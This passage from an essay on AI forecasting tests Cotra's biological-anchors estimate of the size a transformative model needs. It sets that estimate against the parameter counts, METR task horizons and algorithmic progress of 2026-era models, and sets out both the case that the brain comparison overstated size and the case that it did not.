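### The case that the brain comparison overstated the size

Karnofsky suggested checking the size estimate as AI progressed by comparing models with animals that have brains of similar size. If the models turned out to be more capable than the animals, the method was probably overestimating how large a transformative model must be, and if less capable, underestimating it. In 2020, Cotra wrote that her framework implied that models at the time should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which seemed to her consistent with the evidence.

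By Karnofsky's count, the open-weight models of 2026 are about the size of a mouse's brain, and they write software and answer advanced science questions. The leading closed models can do more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a METR time horizon of about 12 hours. The recall method puts that model at about 1.6 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion. Even the upper end is about one-sixtieth of Cotra's central figure.

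The closed models may be much larger than the estimates, but their abilities do not seem to require hundreds of times more parameters than the open models of 2026 in the table, which have between 1 and 1.6 trillion. Mozilla calculates that open-weight models reach the same task lengths as closed models about 4.4 months later.

The comparison could also have been roughly right for 2020 and since become outdated. Cotra's central figure assumes the methods of 2020, and Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms have since improved about threefold a year, or about 730-fold over six years. If inference computation and parameter count shrink in proportion, training computation in her formula grows as the parameter count to the power 1.8. If developers used the whole improvement to shrink the network, 300 trillion parameters would become about 8 trillion. With the 30% annual improvement that Cotra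 assumed, the figure would still be above 100 trillion.

An 8-trillion-parameter model would be within the interval for GPT-5.5. The calculation is only a rough guide, because algorithmic progress also reduces the amount of data a model needs, and nobody knows how the gains divide between data and size. But it suggests that faster algorithmic progress could account for most of the gap in size. If so, the brain may not have been a bad starting point. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's anchors match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go.

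### The case that models still lack abilities that need the size

*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* argues that we cannot directly compare the number of neurons in a brain with the size of a model until models can perform all the tasks that animals can. Language models can't do most of what a mouse does. Rodents seem to devote an unusually large share of their cortex to navigation, for example. A trillion-parameter model trained mostly on text could far exceed a mouse at anything involving text, but its size could still be a poor guide to how large a network the animal's other abilities would need. Hinton's comparison between chatbots and people has the same weakness.

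Current models may also lack the abilities that would make a model transformative. Models that succeed half the time at 12-hour tasks are still far from running a project for months, and no model has multiplied the growth rate of the economy. Erdil suggests that a small model may lose track over a long text or miss more complex patterns, so larger models should gain more from extra reasoning time. If he is right, a small model could match a large one on short tests but fall behind on long tasks.

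In 2020, Cotra thought models might be slow to learn new skills because they were too small. Leading models now do well on the short, unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI does not publish the size of the model that did best, so it is unclear from this result whether greater size was responsible.

GPT-5.5's estimated growth is some evidence that making models larger still helps. On the second most obscure group of questions, it answered 67% correctly without extended reasoning, against 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a model could use a search engine in place of this ability, and the result is little evidence of whether larger models are better at running projects.

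The main difficulty with this explanation is that it can account for almost any failure, because someone can always say that models are too small to do whatever they cannot yet do. Meanwhile, models keep gaining abilities without growing much. In Mozilla's fit to METR's data, the task length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

A working month is about 170 hours, nearly four doublings beyond Opus 4.6, and closed models would reach it in less than two years at that pace. If models of about a trillion parameters can do so, month-long software projects do not require a network close to the size of the brain. If progress stalls until developers train models ten times larger, the case that size matters will be much stronger. Developers seem unlikely to test a model with 100 trillion parameters for now, because it would cost about as much per hour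 as a skilled worker and would have to do the work noticeably better to be worth running.
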